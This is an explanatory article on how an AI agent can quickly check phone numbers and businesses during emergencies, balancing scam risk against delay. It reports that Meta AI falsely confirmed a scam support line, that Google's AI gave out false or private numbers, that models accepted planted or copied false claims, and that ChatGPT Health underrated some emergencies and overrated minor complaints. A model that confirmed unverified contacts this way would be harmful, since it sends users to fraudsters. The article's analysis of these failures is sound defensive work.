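Simple rules are also easier for people to apply. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, taught participants to judge whether a vehicle approaching a checkpoint was a threat. Some learned a short decision tree of up to three yes-or-no questions, which could end after any answer. Others learned a fuller tree or a table, both of which gave the same verdicts as the short tree. Participants learned the short tree faster and made fewer mistakes with it under time pressure. Earlier work by two of the researchers found that the short tree would produce 60 percent fewer false alarms than unaided soldiers did.

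That advantage matters less for the agent, which can do arithmetic under pressure, than for the people who must inspect its policy or explain it to a user. Doctors at a Michigan hospital had a chart of some 50 probabilities for deciding which patients with chest pain needed the coronary care unit. According to *The power of simplicity*, decisions based on the chart were better than the doctors' own, but the doctors disliked using a tool they didn't understand. Two researchers then replaced it with three questions. Before the chart, the doctors had sent about 90 percent of these patients to the unit, partly for fear of lawsuits, when only about 25 percent belonged there. A company that expects blame for every fraud, but none for leaving a user on a doorstep in the cold for an hour, has a similar reason to make its agent check too much.

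An exact calculation also becomes impractical when the agent has many listings and may check any of them or none. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that finding the best strategy here is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) considers simple strategies in which the searcher decides in advance which single option, if any, they may take unchecked. At least one of these strategies always achieves 80 percent of the best possible result.

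The case for fixed rules is weak when the rules aren't based on data. Jung and colleagues derived theirs from tens of thousands of recorded outcomes. Someone who writes "always run one check on a locksmith" without such records is still guessing p, L and D, but without stating the guesses. Jung and colleagues also assumed that their rule would not change which defendants came before the court, whereas a designer can't assume that a verification rule won't change what scammers do.

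A fixed rule also fails in conditions its author didn't have in mind. The rule "Run one two-minute check, and call if the locksmith passes" is right in New York on both nights, but in West Harrison a locksmith who passes is still slightly more likely than not to be a fraud. Following the rule there on the milder night would cost the user about $71 on average, while dropping the listing would cost her $20 if a better source was available.

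A designer can get most of the benefit of both a calculation and a simple rule by doing the calculation beforehand and giving the agent a short rule based on the result. The rule might have three steps. If someone is in danger and a public emergency number covers the situation, the agent calls it. If the user already has a trusted number, such as one in her bank's app, the agent uses that. Otherwise, it looks up the trade and the place in a table that shows whether to call, check or look elsewhere, with separate columns for users who can wait and those who can't. The designer would recalculate the table as new fraud figures came in, and anyone who disagreed with an entry could see which figure to dispute.

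## How to check a phone number or business quickly

An agent checking a contact should start with evidence that is quick to get and hard for a scammer to fake, such as the number printed on a bank card. The steps below follow that order. The times are rough estimates for an agent that can browse the web and read the user's email.

| Step | Likely time | How it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Use a contact the user already has | 5–30 seconds | The number is out of date, or it comes from a scammer's email |
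| 2. Open the company's own site at a known address | 10–20 seconds | A scammer has made a false number appear there |
| 3. Look in an official register | 20–60 seconds | The trade has no register, or the scammer borrows a real firm's name |
| 4. Find a second independent source | 20–60 seconds | The second source is a copy of the first |
| 5. Ask a test question on the call | 30–60 seconds | The scammer has a good answer ready |
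| 6. Limit what the user pays and reveals | None | The user pays in cash at the door |

The agent can skip to the call as soon as it finds a number it can trust. For a bank or an airline, it will usually find one at the first or second step. For a locksmith the user has never hired, it will usually need the later steps. At their upper estimates, the first four steps take just under three minutes in total, which is less than the 3.3 minutes that a check was worth in the New York lockout. The limit in the last step applies to every call.

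### Numbers the user already has

The FTC (2025), the US consumer protection agency, tells people who are paying a bill to call the number on the bill rather than assume a number from a search is genuine. iDrop News' *FBI Says ‘Take a Beat’* recommends comparing a bank's number with the one on the back of the card. The card is a useful check because a scammer who fills the web with false pages still can't change the number printed on it.

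A company the user already trusts can also refer them to one they don't know. The California Bureau of Security and Investigative Services, which licenses locksmiths, advises people locked out of their cars to call their car insurer first, because the insurer may recommend locksmiths or cover the cost.

Old contact details can stop working, as Marcia Hannon found with the number on her Swiss ticket. Emails are riskier than printed documents because some may be phishing. An agent searching an inbox for an airline's phone number should prefer a message that matches something the user did, such as the confirmation of a booking she paid for.

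When the agent compares two numbers, it should compare every digit. The Boston television station WHDH (2025) reports that scammers buy numbers very similar to real customer service lines.

### False numbers on genuine websites

The next best source is the company's website, but how the agent gets there matters. Malwarebytes' *Scammers hijack websites of Bank of America, Netflix, Microsoft, and more* (June 2025) described how scammers made their own phone numbers appear on real company sites without breaking into them.

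The trick uses the site's search box. When someone searches Netflix's help pages, the results page repeats the search words, which are also part of its web address. The scammers wrote an address whose "search words" were a message containing their phone number, then bought a Google advertisement that linked to it. Anyone who clicked saw a genuine Netflix page, with Netflix's name in the address bar and the false number in what looked like a search result. On Apple's site, the message made it look as if the search had found nothing and the visitor should call instead.

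Bfore's *How Tech Support Scams Exploit Google Ads and Trusted Websites* suggests that many sites had this weakness. Bfore, which sells protection against impersonation, tested the search boxes of 50 large US companies and found 43 open to the trick. On 32 of the sites, the inserted number appeared prominently. Bfore published the research in April 2025 and cautions that it doesn't measure how many sites are vulnerable now.

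An agent that trusted every page on Netflix's domain would have accepted the scammer's number. An agent can avoid this mistake with little effort by opening the home page and following the site's menu to the contact page. If it has already followed a link, it should check the web address for a phone number or words such as "Call Now". Reloading the page without the search words should remove an inserted number.

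Checking a phone number against the company's website works only if the agent knew the website's address before it began searching. A fake locksmith can build a website in an afternoon and put the same number on it as on his map listing.

### Official registers

A licensing register can provide independent evidence about an unfamiliar firm. California lets anyone look up a locksmith's licence online. Financial regulators keep similar lists, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority publishes contact details for the firms it authorizes.

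Some places have no register to search. Minnesota doesn't require locksmiths to have a licence, yet some out-of-state companies falsely claimed to be licensed, according to the state Attorney General's *Out-of-State Companies Posing as Local Locksmiths*. An agent that knew this would treat a claimed Minnesota locksmith licence as a warning sign, but it should not hold a missing licence against a locksmith there.

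A register entry shows that a firm exists, but not that the number in the listing belongs to it. A scammer can use a real locksmith's name and licence number. If the register includes a phone number, the agent should call that one. Otherwise, it needs another source that links the firm to the listed number.

Advertising platforms' checks have the same gap. In Which?'s *Scammers are hiding behind Google's ‘click-to-call’ ads*, Andy Cooney of the security firm Marcode explains that Google's verification proves only that a real company is buying the ad. That company may have nothing to do with the brand it advertises.

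### Why counting sources fails

A phone number that appears on many websites may still be fake, because scammers may be behind all of them, as with the ten sources for Google's Emirates answer. *This Airline Scam Is All Over Google Right Now*, from Fodor's, shows a search for "Air Canada flight change" in which half of the results came from scammers.

Repetition also influences language models. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) gave four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. Some prompts included one news report supporting the claim. Others included three identical reports from different outlets, sometimes with a note that all three came from one wire story.

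| Model | Accepted after one report | Accepted after three copies | Accepted after three copies and the note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation even when the prompt told them not to. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted most claims after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro applied the note too strictly and also rejected every true claim that came with it. An agent that did the same would turn away genuine businesses. Newer, stronger models may handle copies better.

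A simple counting rule did even worse. Metales and colleagues simulated news in which each false claim had one original report and ten copies, while half of the true claims came from a single source. A rule that required three reports before accepting a claim accepted all of the false claims and only a quarter of the true ones.

They then used a program that detects copied text, and required reports from two groups that the program considered separate. This rule still accepted 57 percent of the false claims, because a single missed copy could count as a second source. The program recognized each copy 92 percent of the time, so its chance of missing at least one of the ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent. With 30 copies, the chance would be about 92 percent.

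A counting rule therefore rewards scammers for posting more copies. It also penalizes an honest locksmith whose number appears only on his own website.

### Telling copies from independent sources

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracing each source to its "evidence root", the place its information originally came from. Two pages share a root if one reposts or paraphrases the other, or if both rely on the same press release or database, but not if their authors gathered the facts separately. The researchers examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's Chinese search assistant, that had passed a correctness check, and found that a third cited several pages with the same root.

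An agent that required two sources with independent origins would reject most genuine phone numbers, because every correct copy of a company's number originates with the company. The agent should instead check whether one scammer could have produced both sources. A bank's website and the back of its card both come from the bank, but someone who tampers with the website can't alter the card. One scammer could have posted both a Yelp review and a PDF on a university's server, even though they look unrelated.

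Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, show why agreement means so little until the agent has ruled out copying. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is wrong about three of the researchers and two others copy it, so a majority vote gets those three wrong. Suppose two independent sources are right with probabilities A₁ and A₂, and there are n equally likely wrong answers. The probability that both give the same wrong answer is

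(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n

When two pages list the same phone number, either the number is right or the pages share an origin. If two independent sources are each right 90 percent of the time, and there are ten million equally likely wrong numbers, the chance that both list the same wrong one is one in a billion. An out-of-date number is an exception, because two directories may each have recorded it correctly years ago.

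Searching for the number takes a few seconds and can reveal that pages listing it share an origin, as it would have for the false cruise-line number that Alex Rivlin called. Identical wording or the same wrong address on two pages also suggests that they have the same author.

Scammers can hide copied wording by having a language model rewrite it. When Metales and colleagues had phi4 rewrite 200 news articles, their program for detecting copied text caught none of the rewrites. A second test, which measured how many of the names, dates and figures in an article were new, caught 91 percent of the rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17 percent of pairs in which journalists had written their own stories from the same source. The researchers found no solution for separate sources that coordinate on a lie without copying each other.

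An agent in a hurry learns more by asking who could have written a page than by comparing its wording with other pages. In Schlichtkrull's experiment with planted documents, a warning about the source reduced errors more than a fact-check did for all 19 models. GPT-4.1 repeated claims from 90 percent of the false documents without help, 45 percent with a fact-check and 25 percent with a source warning.

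### When there is no number to find

In 2024 Dave Gaudreau, a former politician from Manitoba, Canada, wanted help moving his Facebook app to a new phone. He found a support number online but suspected a scam, so he asked Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger, whether it was a Facebook help line. The chatbot answered that the number was "indeed a legitimate Facebook support number" (Willison, 2024).

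heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters* describes what happened next. Gaudreau called, and the scammers persuaded him to install an app on his phone. They used his PayPal account to buy a $500 Apple gift card and tried to buy Bitcoin with his credit card. His bank blocked the Bitcoin purchase, and PayPal refunded the $500. Facebook did not offer telephone support to its users, so any number the chatbot confirmed would have been false.

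Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called the chatbot's answer a hallucination, meaning the model made it up. Seer Interactive found that AI systems that search the web rarely invent numbers. In tests by Metales and colleagues, models accepted at most 1 percent of the false claims when they saw no supporting report. But with one report, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the claims most of the time, and a planted page can serve as that report. Neither study asked a model, as Gaudreau did, whether a number supplied by the user was genuine.

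AI systems have also kept giving out numbers for support lines that don't exist. The Indian food delivery company Swiggy warns on its website that it has no official customer care lines, but Google's AI Mode listed three contact numbers, according to Tech Edition (2025). One was for businesses joining Swiggy as partners, and the other two were in no official directory. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out Your Real Phone Number* reports that in 2026, Google's Gemini gave people looking for support from the payment service PayBox a private individual's phone number. PayBox said it had no support line on WhatsApp.

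One reason may be that chatbots tend not to leave a question unanswered. The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, compared chatbots' answers about public services with official sources. It found that the chatbots rarely replied that they didn't know the answer, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

A designer should therefore let the agent end a search by reporting that a company has no phone support. The agent needs positive evidence for this, such as Swiggy's warning or an official contact page that offers only chat and email. If the line is closed until eight, the number is disconnected or the search found nothing, the agent should report that instead, because the user's next step will be different.

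### Questions and limits on the call

Wisconsin DATCP's *Hiring a Locksmith* advises asking for the firm's legal name if someone answers with a generic phrase such as "locksmith services", and calling another locksmith if the person refuses to give it. The State of Connecticut's *Locksmith Scams* recommends hanging up if the person can't provide an exact address.

An answer is much more informative if the agent can compare it with something it already knows. For example, if a locksmith gives a licence number, the agent can check that the number belongs to the firm he named.

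Test questions work less well on scammers who impersonate large companies, because they can prepare. When Canada's public broadcaster, CBC, called the number Gaudreau had used, a man gave a name that matched the LinkedIn profile of a Facebook employee. The profile's owner denied any involvement.

A contact who correctly answers a question about the user's seat may not work for the airline, because on many airline websites anyone with the booking reference and surname can look it up. The FTC (2024) warns that fake airline representatives ask for booking numbers, so an agent shouldn't give one to a suspicious contact as part of a test.

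The agent should set limits before it calls, in case a scammer has passed every check. It should never reveal a password or a one-time code, or let the other party control the user's device. When a researcher for Which? called a number in a false advertisement, scammers asked for the password to a mobile phone account, which could have let them take over the phone number.

A limit on payments should reflect what the service normally costs. AARP says passengers whose flights are cancelled usually don't have to pay for rebooking, so the agent has a reason to hang up on a supposed airline employee who asks for money. The archived US consumer guidance *Finding a Locksmith* says fraudulent locksmiths insist on cash, so an agent calling a locksmith also has to tell the user the limit.

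### Short codes and verified calls

In Britain, bank customers can skip most of this procedure by dialling 159. The caller says the bank's name or enters it on the keypad, and the service connects the call to that bank. Scammers can't spoof the number, according to MoneySavingExpert (2025). An agent can store 159 in advance and use it as it would a public emergency number.

The service began in 2021 and has handled more than a million calls. Stop Scams UK runs it, and its *Six new brands join 159* reports 27 members and more than 1,300 calls a day. The service covers more than 99 percent of British retail current accounts, according to Neighbourhood Alert's *Stop Scams*. But 159 is only for banks and other financial firms, so it wouldn't have helped Hannon reach her airline.

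Verified business calling shows people which company is calling them. Some banks offer their own version, such as the one described in Which?'s *New Nationwide call checker tool*. These tools protect customers from fake incoming calls, but they don't help an agent looking for a number to dial. They could still be useful if the company offers to call back.

Signed contact records would suit an agent better. A company would publish its phone numbers with a digital signature, and the agent could confirm almost instantly that nobody had altered them. A number inserted through a search box would have no valid signature. The agent would still need a reliable way to tell which signature was the company's, and a fake locksmith could sign his own number.

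### Three cases from request to action

Suppose the woman locked out of her home lives in California. The agent asks whether anyone is in danger and whether someone nearby has a spare key. She says no to both. In about 15 seconds, the agent searches her email for her landlord's number and her home insurance policy. The landlord doesn't answer, and the policy doesn't cover lockouts.

The agent then finds a locksmith on the map and confirms in the state register that his licence is active. It calls and asks for his legal name, his licence number and the full price, including travel. So far it has told him only her neighbourhood and the type of lock.

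The locksmith's answers match the register, so the agent stops checking, gives him the user's address and books him. If he had refused to name his firm, the agent would have called someone else. It tells the user: "A licensed locksmith will be there in about 35 minutes. He quoted $150 in total. Ask to see his licence before he starts. If he raises the price or wants to drill the lock, you can refuse, and I'll find someone else."

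In Minnesota, the agent couldn't look for a state licence, so it would compare the firm's legal name and address with an independent source and rely more on the price limit.

Suppose an airline cancels a man's evening flight and he asks the agent to phone customer service. The agent opens the airline's app, which takes about ten seconds and may let him choose another flight without a call. If it does, the agent doesn't need a phone number and can ask, "The airline has offered you a seat at 7:10 tomorrow morning at no extra cost. Shall I accept it?"

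If he needs to speak to someone, the agent tries the number in the app and then the one on the airline's contact page. At the airport, he can also go to the airline's desk. Suppose he is at home, neither number works, and the chat has 47 people ahead of him, as it did for Hannon. The agent should stop looking for a number in ordinary search results and join the chat while it tries other official routes. It tells him: "I haven't found a working phone number for the airline. I found another number online, but I can't confirm that it belongs to the airline, so I haven't called it. I've joined the chat, and you're 48th in line."

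In the last case, a man in Britain sees a payment he didn't make and realizes that his card is missing. He can't read the number on the back of the card, but he has his bank's app and can dial 159. The agent shouldn't search for the bank's number or check a second source, because the delay would give the thief more time. It should tell him: "Freeze the card in your bank's app now, if it lets you. Then call 159 and say your bank's name. Don't give anyone your PIN or move money to a 'safe account'."

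If he learned about the theft from a phone call, the agent should first tell him to hang up. Which?'s *Is it really your bank calling?* recommends waiting five minutes before calling the bank, probably because a scammer can sometimes keep a landline open. Using a different phone should avoid the wait. In a country without a service like 159, he could use the number in the app or on a bank statement.

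## What delay costs, and how to keep it short

How long an agent can spend on checks depends on whether the user is in danger, losing money or merely inconvenienced. When someone's life is in danger, though, failing to recognize the emergency is a greater risk than a slow check.

### Danger to life

In a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent for each minute without CPR or a defibrillator. A three-minute check could therefore reduce the patient's chance by about a fifth or more. The check is unnecessary because the agent already has the emergency number.

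The agent does have to recognize that it should call. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health soon after its launch in January 2026. They wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers, ranging from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department.

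In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 were about either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (acidic blood caused by a lack of insulin). In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. It made no such mistakes in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

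In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the 52 percent failure rate came from the test's setup. They gave six other models the original descriptions of the same two illnesses, using only one of the 16 versions and running each description twice per model. With the original answer format, the models chose too little urgency in 8 of 48 responses, or 17 percent. When the models could answer in their own words, the rate rose to 50 percent, but in every response counted as a failure, they told the patient to get care the same day. The scoring scale had no same-day option, so these answers counted as advice to wait 24 to 48 hours.

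The format could also have the opposite effect. In a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with the letter of an option, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could write freely.

Free text is probably the fairer test of a chatbot, whose users read its advice and decide what to do. The forced choice is closer to an agent's situation, since an agent either calls the emergency number or doesn't. If it warns that the symptoms could be serious and then spends ten minutes looking for a late-night pharmacy, the warning may not help much.

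Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports results for questions about breathing problems, with 50 high-risk responses per model. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8 percent of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16 percent and Grok 4.1 in 22 percent. If each of ChatGPT-5.5's four mistakes delayed care by a day, the average high-risk patient would wait almost two hours longer, far more time than checking a phone number should take. Some of the mistakes may have been milder.

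AI systems don't always do worse than the services they might replace. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini each recognized all five emergencies. The online symptom checker of NHS 111, Britain's non-emergency health line, recognized four and recommended a call with a nurse for the other, an acute form of glaucoma. Five cases are too few to rank the three systems.

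An agent can't use its own confidence to detect when it has missed something. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence when they gave advice. They rated it high 95.6 percent of the time, including in all 23 cases where they underestimated an emergency.

Reassuring details can also mislead AI systems. When Ramaswamy and colleagues described a patient with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions without laboratory results but in none of the 16 with normal results, although normal blood tests don't make a suicidal patient safer. In borderline cases, the share of changed recommendations rose from 3 to 13 percent when family or friends played down the symptoms, and about half of all the changes were toward less urgent care.

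A designer could respond with a short list of danger signs, such as trouble breathing, that lead to the emergency number whatever else the user mentions. This would cause false alarms. ChatGPT Health was already too cautious in 83 of 128 responses to minor complaints, but it mostly suggested a doctor's appointment and never sent these patients to the emergency department. An agent that called an ambulance for them would use up a much scarcer resource. One quick question, such as whether the person can speak normally, is a reasonable compromise when the signs are unclear, but not when someone has collapsed.

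### Stolen money

Stolen money can often be recovered for a while after it leaves the victim's account. In the United States, an FBI team asks banks to freeze it. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the team handled 3,900 cases in 2025 involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft. Banks froze $679 million of that, or 58 percent.

In a case from August 2025, people buying a home received an email that seemed to come from their lawyers and wired more than $449,000 to a criminal's account. They reported the fraud to their bank, and their real lawyers tried without success to contact the receiving bank. The FBI's team then asked the receiving bank for a freeze and learned that the full amount was still there. The buyers had been calling genuine institutions, so people can lose time on the wrong contact even when that contact isn't a fraud.

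The FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence" and that they should immediately ask their own bank to recall the money. When criminals take over an account, they may send 50 or more transfers to different banks at the same time. Each receiving account can then pass the money on again, so the number of banks that need to act keeps growing.

The 58 percent success rate covers only cases that met the team's criteria, and those averaged about $300,000, so it isn't the chance that an ordinary victim recovers her money. For victims aged 60 and over, banks froze about half of the reported losses. The FBI's figures support acting fast, but they don't break down the success rate by how quickly people reported the theft, so a designer can't use them to estimate how much a ten-minute delay would reduce the chance of recovery.

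Deadlines for refunds are much longer. A US customer who reports a lost debit card within two business days of noticing is generally liable for at most $50, and for up to $500 if she reports it later. Her liability can grow further if she ignores her bank statement for more than 60 days. A sensible check wouldn't make her miss these deadlines. But these rules cover payments she didn't authorize, so they may not protect her if a scammer on a fake support line persuades her to send the money herself.

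Britain also requires payment firms to refund many victims who were tricked into sending money. From October 2024 to March 2026, firms reimbursed 88 percent of the money lost in cases the requirement covers, according to the PSR (2026), the country's payments regulator. They closed 82 percent of claims within five business days. Even a victim who gets everything back may therefore go several days without the money, which matters if the rent is due.

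An invented example shows how a fake phone number and a slow check can both cost a customer money. A thief is taking $100 a minute from her account, which holds $5,000. If the agent calls a fake support line, she spends 20 minutes on the phone with a scammer. The thief takes $2,000 in that time, and the scammer gets the other $3,000. If the agent first spends three minutes checking the number, the thief takes $300 during the check.

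Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the number is fake. Calling it unchecked then costs $100 on average, so a three-minute check does more harm than good even if it is always right. If the chance is 10 percent, calling unchecked costs $500, and the check is worth it. Finding the number in the bank's app takes about ten seconds and costs $17, which is less than calling unchecked or doing the three-minute check. If the customer can stop the thief by freezing the card first, she loses nothing more while the agent spends three minutes checking.

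### Missed flights and locked doors

A few minutes' delay usually makes little difference to a pressing inconvenience. Richard, the grandfather in Bolton, waited 40 minutes for his locksmith, and a three-minute check would have made that 43.

Waiting may do a traveler little harm until the last seat is sold or the last train leaves, and then it may do a lot. Suppose a stranded passenger would pay $200 to avoid a night in a hotel, and there is a 2 percent chance that someone else takes the last seat during a three-minute check. The check then costs him $4 on average. The false cruise-line agent charged Alex Rivlin $768. If each fake number led to a loss of that size, a check that caught every fake would save money on average as long as more than about one number in 190 were false.

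Immediately after a cancellation, a planeload of people may want the same few seats. If the chance of losing the seat during the three minutes a check takes is 30 percent, the check costs an average of $60 and is worthwhile only if at least one number in 13 is false. An agent should therefore find out what the user could miss and when. If the user's train leaves in four hours, the agent has plenty of time to check.

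### What Britain learned from holding payments

Banks face a similar choice when a payment looks suspicious, and Britain has given them more time to investigate. A payment must normally reach the recipient's account by the end of the next business day, as the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024) and its companion summary explain. Since 30 October 2024, a bank that suspects fraud can take up to 72 hours longer, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The maximum is four business days, which can be six calendar days with a weekend in between.

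The bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from Britain's financial regulator, explains that these grounds must rest on objective facts. An unusual payment may justify questions, but it isn't suspicious for that reason alone. The same standard would suit an agent, since a midnight request for a locksmith is unusual for the user but doesn't suggest that the locksmith is a fraud.

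The FCA originally planned to list specific risk factors. Some firms objected that banks might then delay every payment that matched one of them. Others wanted to keep the list because they thought it would protect genuine payments from needless delay. The FCA removed it and left more to the banks' judgement. If a designer put "the user is in a hurry" on an agent's list of risk factors, the agent might likewise delay every request from a user in a hurry.

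A bank that holds a payment has to tell the customer, give its reasons and explain what information would help. It must also cover any interest and charges that result directly from the delay, such as a late fee on a credit card, but it doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as those from a missed investment. Banks therefore bear only part of the losses their delays cause, and the same is likely to be true of a company whose agent keeps a user waiting.

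It is hard to tell how much fraud the holds have prevented. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) estimates that losses to scams in which victims send the money themselves fell by £73 million a year. Frontier attributes much of this to the refund requirement, which took effect three weeks before the power to hold payments. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23 percent. This suggests that firms acted because they would have to pay refunds, although firms with unusually high rates would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

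Firms used payment holds alongside customer warnings, better monitoring and specialist fraud teams, and the evaluation doesn't separate their effects. Annual losses from international scams, which the refund requirement doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Some scammers may have switched to payments that banks watched less closely. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, says that the evaluation undercounts scams that victims take months to discover, such as romance fraud.

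Even less is known about the harm to genuine payments. Firms told Frontier Economics that they had frozen more payments and asked customers more questions, but gave no comparable figures for how often they held payments or how many of the held payments were genuine. One firm worried about companies that couldn't pay their staff. Another said it held more payments at first, but later resolved cases faster and stopped fewer genuine payments. The financial ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays, which is mildly reassuring, though many people don't complain.

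The government foresaw this problem and promised in a ministerial statement of March 2024 that the FCA would discuss reporting requirements with firms so that it could monitor whether they used the power proportionately (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's cost estimates, warned about delays to genuine payments and recommended a stronger plan for evaluation. More than two years after the statement, the independent evaluators still couldn't measure the harm. A company that adds checks to its agent should record from the first day how long each check takes and how many genuine businesses it turns away.

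### Taking a safe step first

Before checking a contact, an agent can often help the user limit the damage without involving that contact at all.

| Emergency | Safe first step | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger to life | Call the public emergency number | The agent can't make emergency calls, or doesn't know where the user is |
| Stolen card | Freeze it in the bank's app | The thief has the phone too, or is using bank transfers |
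| Burst pipe | Shut off the water | The user can't find the valve, or it is stuck |
| Cancelled flight | Look for a free replacement seat in the airline's app | Accepting it may mean giving up a refund or a better flight |
| Lockout | Call whoever has a spare key | Nobody answers |

Shutting off the water stops a burst pipe from doing more damage. Being without water is inconvenient, but the user then has time to compare plumbers and doesn't have to accept the first one's price.

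A safe step can also cause trouble. Suppose a driver breaks down late at night and finds his wallet missing. Freezing all his cards would protect his money, but might also block the card on his phone that he needs to pay for the tow truck. The agent should ask which cards are missing and how he plans to pay, which takes perhaps ten seconds. It can then freeze the missing cards and leave another one working. If he has only one card and a thief is using it, the agent should still freeze it and ask whether his insurer can pay the towing company directly.

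The agent also needs to confirm that the step worked. If the banking app returns an error but the agent tells the user the card is frozen, he will stop hurrying while the thief keeps spending.

### Checking during time the user spends waiting anyway

While a user is number 48 in an airline's chat queue, the agent can check another phone number without delaying them. It can also dial a number and check it while the phone rings or hold music plays, but it should not give a booking reference or card number until the check is finished.

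Checking while on hold works best with companies that answer slowly, but scammers tend to answer fast, as Marcia Hannon found. An agent that checks only then will check fake support lines the least, so it must also be willing to keep the other person waiting or hang up and call back.

An agent has much more time to check a locksmith during his drive than during the call. The four lookups described earlier together take less than three minutes, and he may need 35 minutes to arrive. The agent could do the quickest check, send him to the right street, and finish the other checks while he drives, giving him the house number only if he passes them.

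If the agent sends a locksmith before finishing its checks and he then fails them, the user may owe an honest firm for a wasted trip, or a fake locksmith may already be close enough to see her on the doorstep. Saving three minutes is hardly worth that risk for a woman alone at midnight, so the agent should finish its checks first. Sending someone early makes more sense when water is coming through the ceiling of an office building and the agent is calling a plumber.

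Calling several firms at once also saves time, as long as the agent books only one. If it books two and cancels the slower one, an honest locksmith wastes a trip, and local firms may soon stop accepting calls from AI agents.

### Delaying the payment and letting the call go ahead

Scammers posing as airline staff do most of their harm when they charge the traveller's card. An AI agent can therefore talk to the supposed airline straight away and ask what seats are available, but wait to pay until it has confirmed that the phone number is the airline's. American Express protected Hannon in a similar way when it stopped the charge to her card.

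If a genuine airline holds a seat for 20 minutes, the agent has far more time than it needs to check. Without a hold, the user may lose the seat during the delay. Paying through the airline's own website or app solves the problems of both fraud and delay, because a scammer on the phone never gets the card number and a genuine employee has little reason to object.

Delaying payment doesn't help when the scammer wants something other than money. A fake fraud line, for example, may ask for a one-time code or remote access, which the agent should always refuse. Delay also fails when the user pays in person, because a locksmith who has opened the door and wants cash won't wait while the agent looks him up.

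### Contacts checked in advance

The FBI's team can act quickly partly because it already has a contact at the receiving bank. According to IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the team sends that contact the details and asks for a freeze.

An agent can prepare in much the same way. When a user adds a bank card, it can save the bank's phone number from the back. When she books a flight, it can save the airline's contact details from the booking and confirm them on the airline's website. When she moves home, it can find a licensed locksmith and a plumber nearby, preferably two of each in case one doesn't answer at night. These checks take as long as they would in an emergency, but the user isn't waiting for help while the agent does them.

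A company with many users could check a city's locksmiths once and share the results with every user. It could run slow checks that no single user would wait for, such as confirming with a licensing office that a phone number belongs to the firm. But a shared list gives scammers one valuable target, and a mistake on it could harm every user in the city. An honest locksmith left off the list would also lose work, as some plumbers probably did in San Diego.

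Saved contacts go out of date, as the number on Hannon's ticket did, and a list of locksmiths near home doesn't help someone locked out of a holiday flat. The agent should test the numbers every few months and again shortly before a trip, and it should store them somewhere the user can reach if her phone is stolen.

### Setting a time limit

An agent that finds nothing conclusive could search indefinitely, so it needs a time limit. When life is in danger and a public emergency number covers the situation, the limit is zero. For a stolen card, 30 seconds is probably enough to find out whether the user has a trusted way to reach the bank, and she can freeze the card during that time. For a lockout, the earlier calculation gave about three minutes. These limits are starting points, and a designer with better data on losses should change them.

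The agent also needs to know what to do if time runs out and it is still unsure. British banks raised this question about payment holds, because after four days they might still be suspicious but have learned nothing new. The FCA replied that a delay doesn't change the conditions under which a bank may refuse a payment. Similarly, running out of time doesn't show an agent that a contact is genuine. If the agent automatically called any number it couldn't show to be fraudulent within three minutes, a scammer would only need to be hard to investigate.

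The agent should tell the user what it found, what it couldn't confirm and what she can do next. For example, it could say, "This firm is in the state register, but I couldn't confirm that the phone number is theirs. I can ask them for a price without giving your address, or call a firm in the next town that I have confirmed. They'd take about 20 minutes longer." This is more useful to her than being told the agent is 85 percent confident, especially since the chatbots' confidence ratings meant little in the psychiatric study.

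If the time limit is too short, the agent may stop just before a slow register loads and leave an anxious user to decide with less evidence than she could have had. If the register is the only check left, the agent can offer to wait another 30 seconds. But the limit should run from the user's original request and not restart with each new contact. In a place like West Harrison, an agent might go through seven listings to find one locksmith who passes. At three minutes each, she would be outside for 21 minutes before anyone set off.

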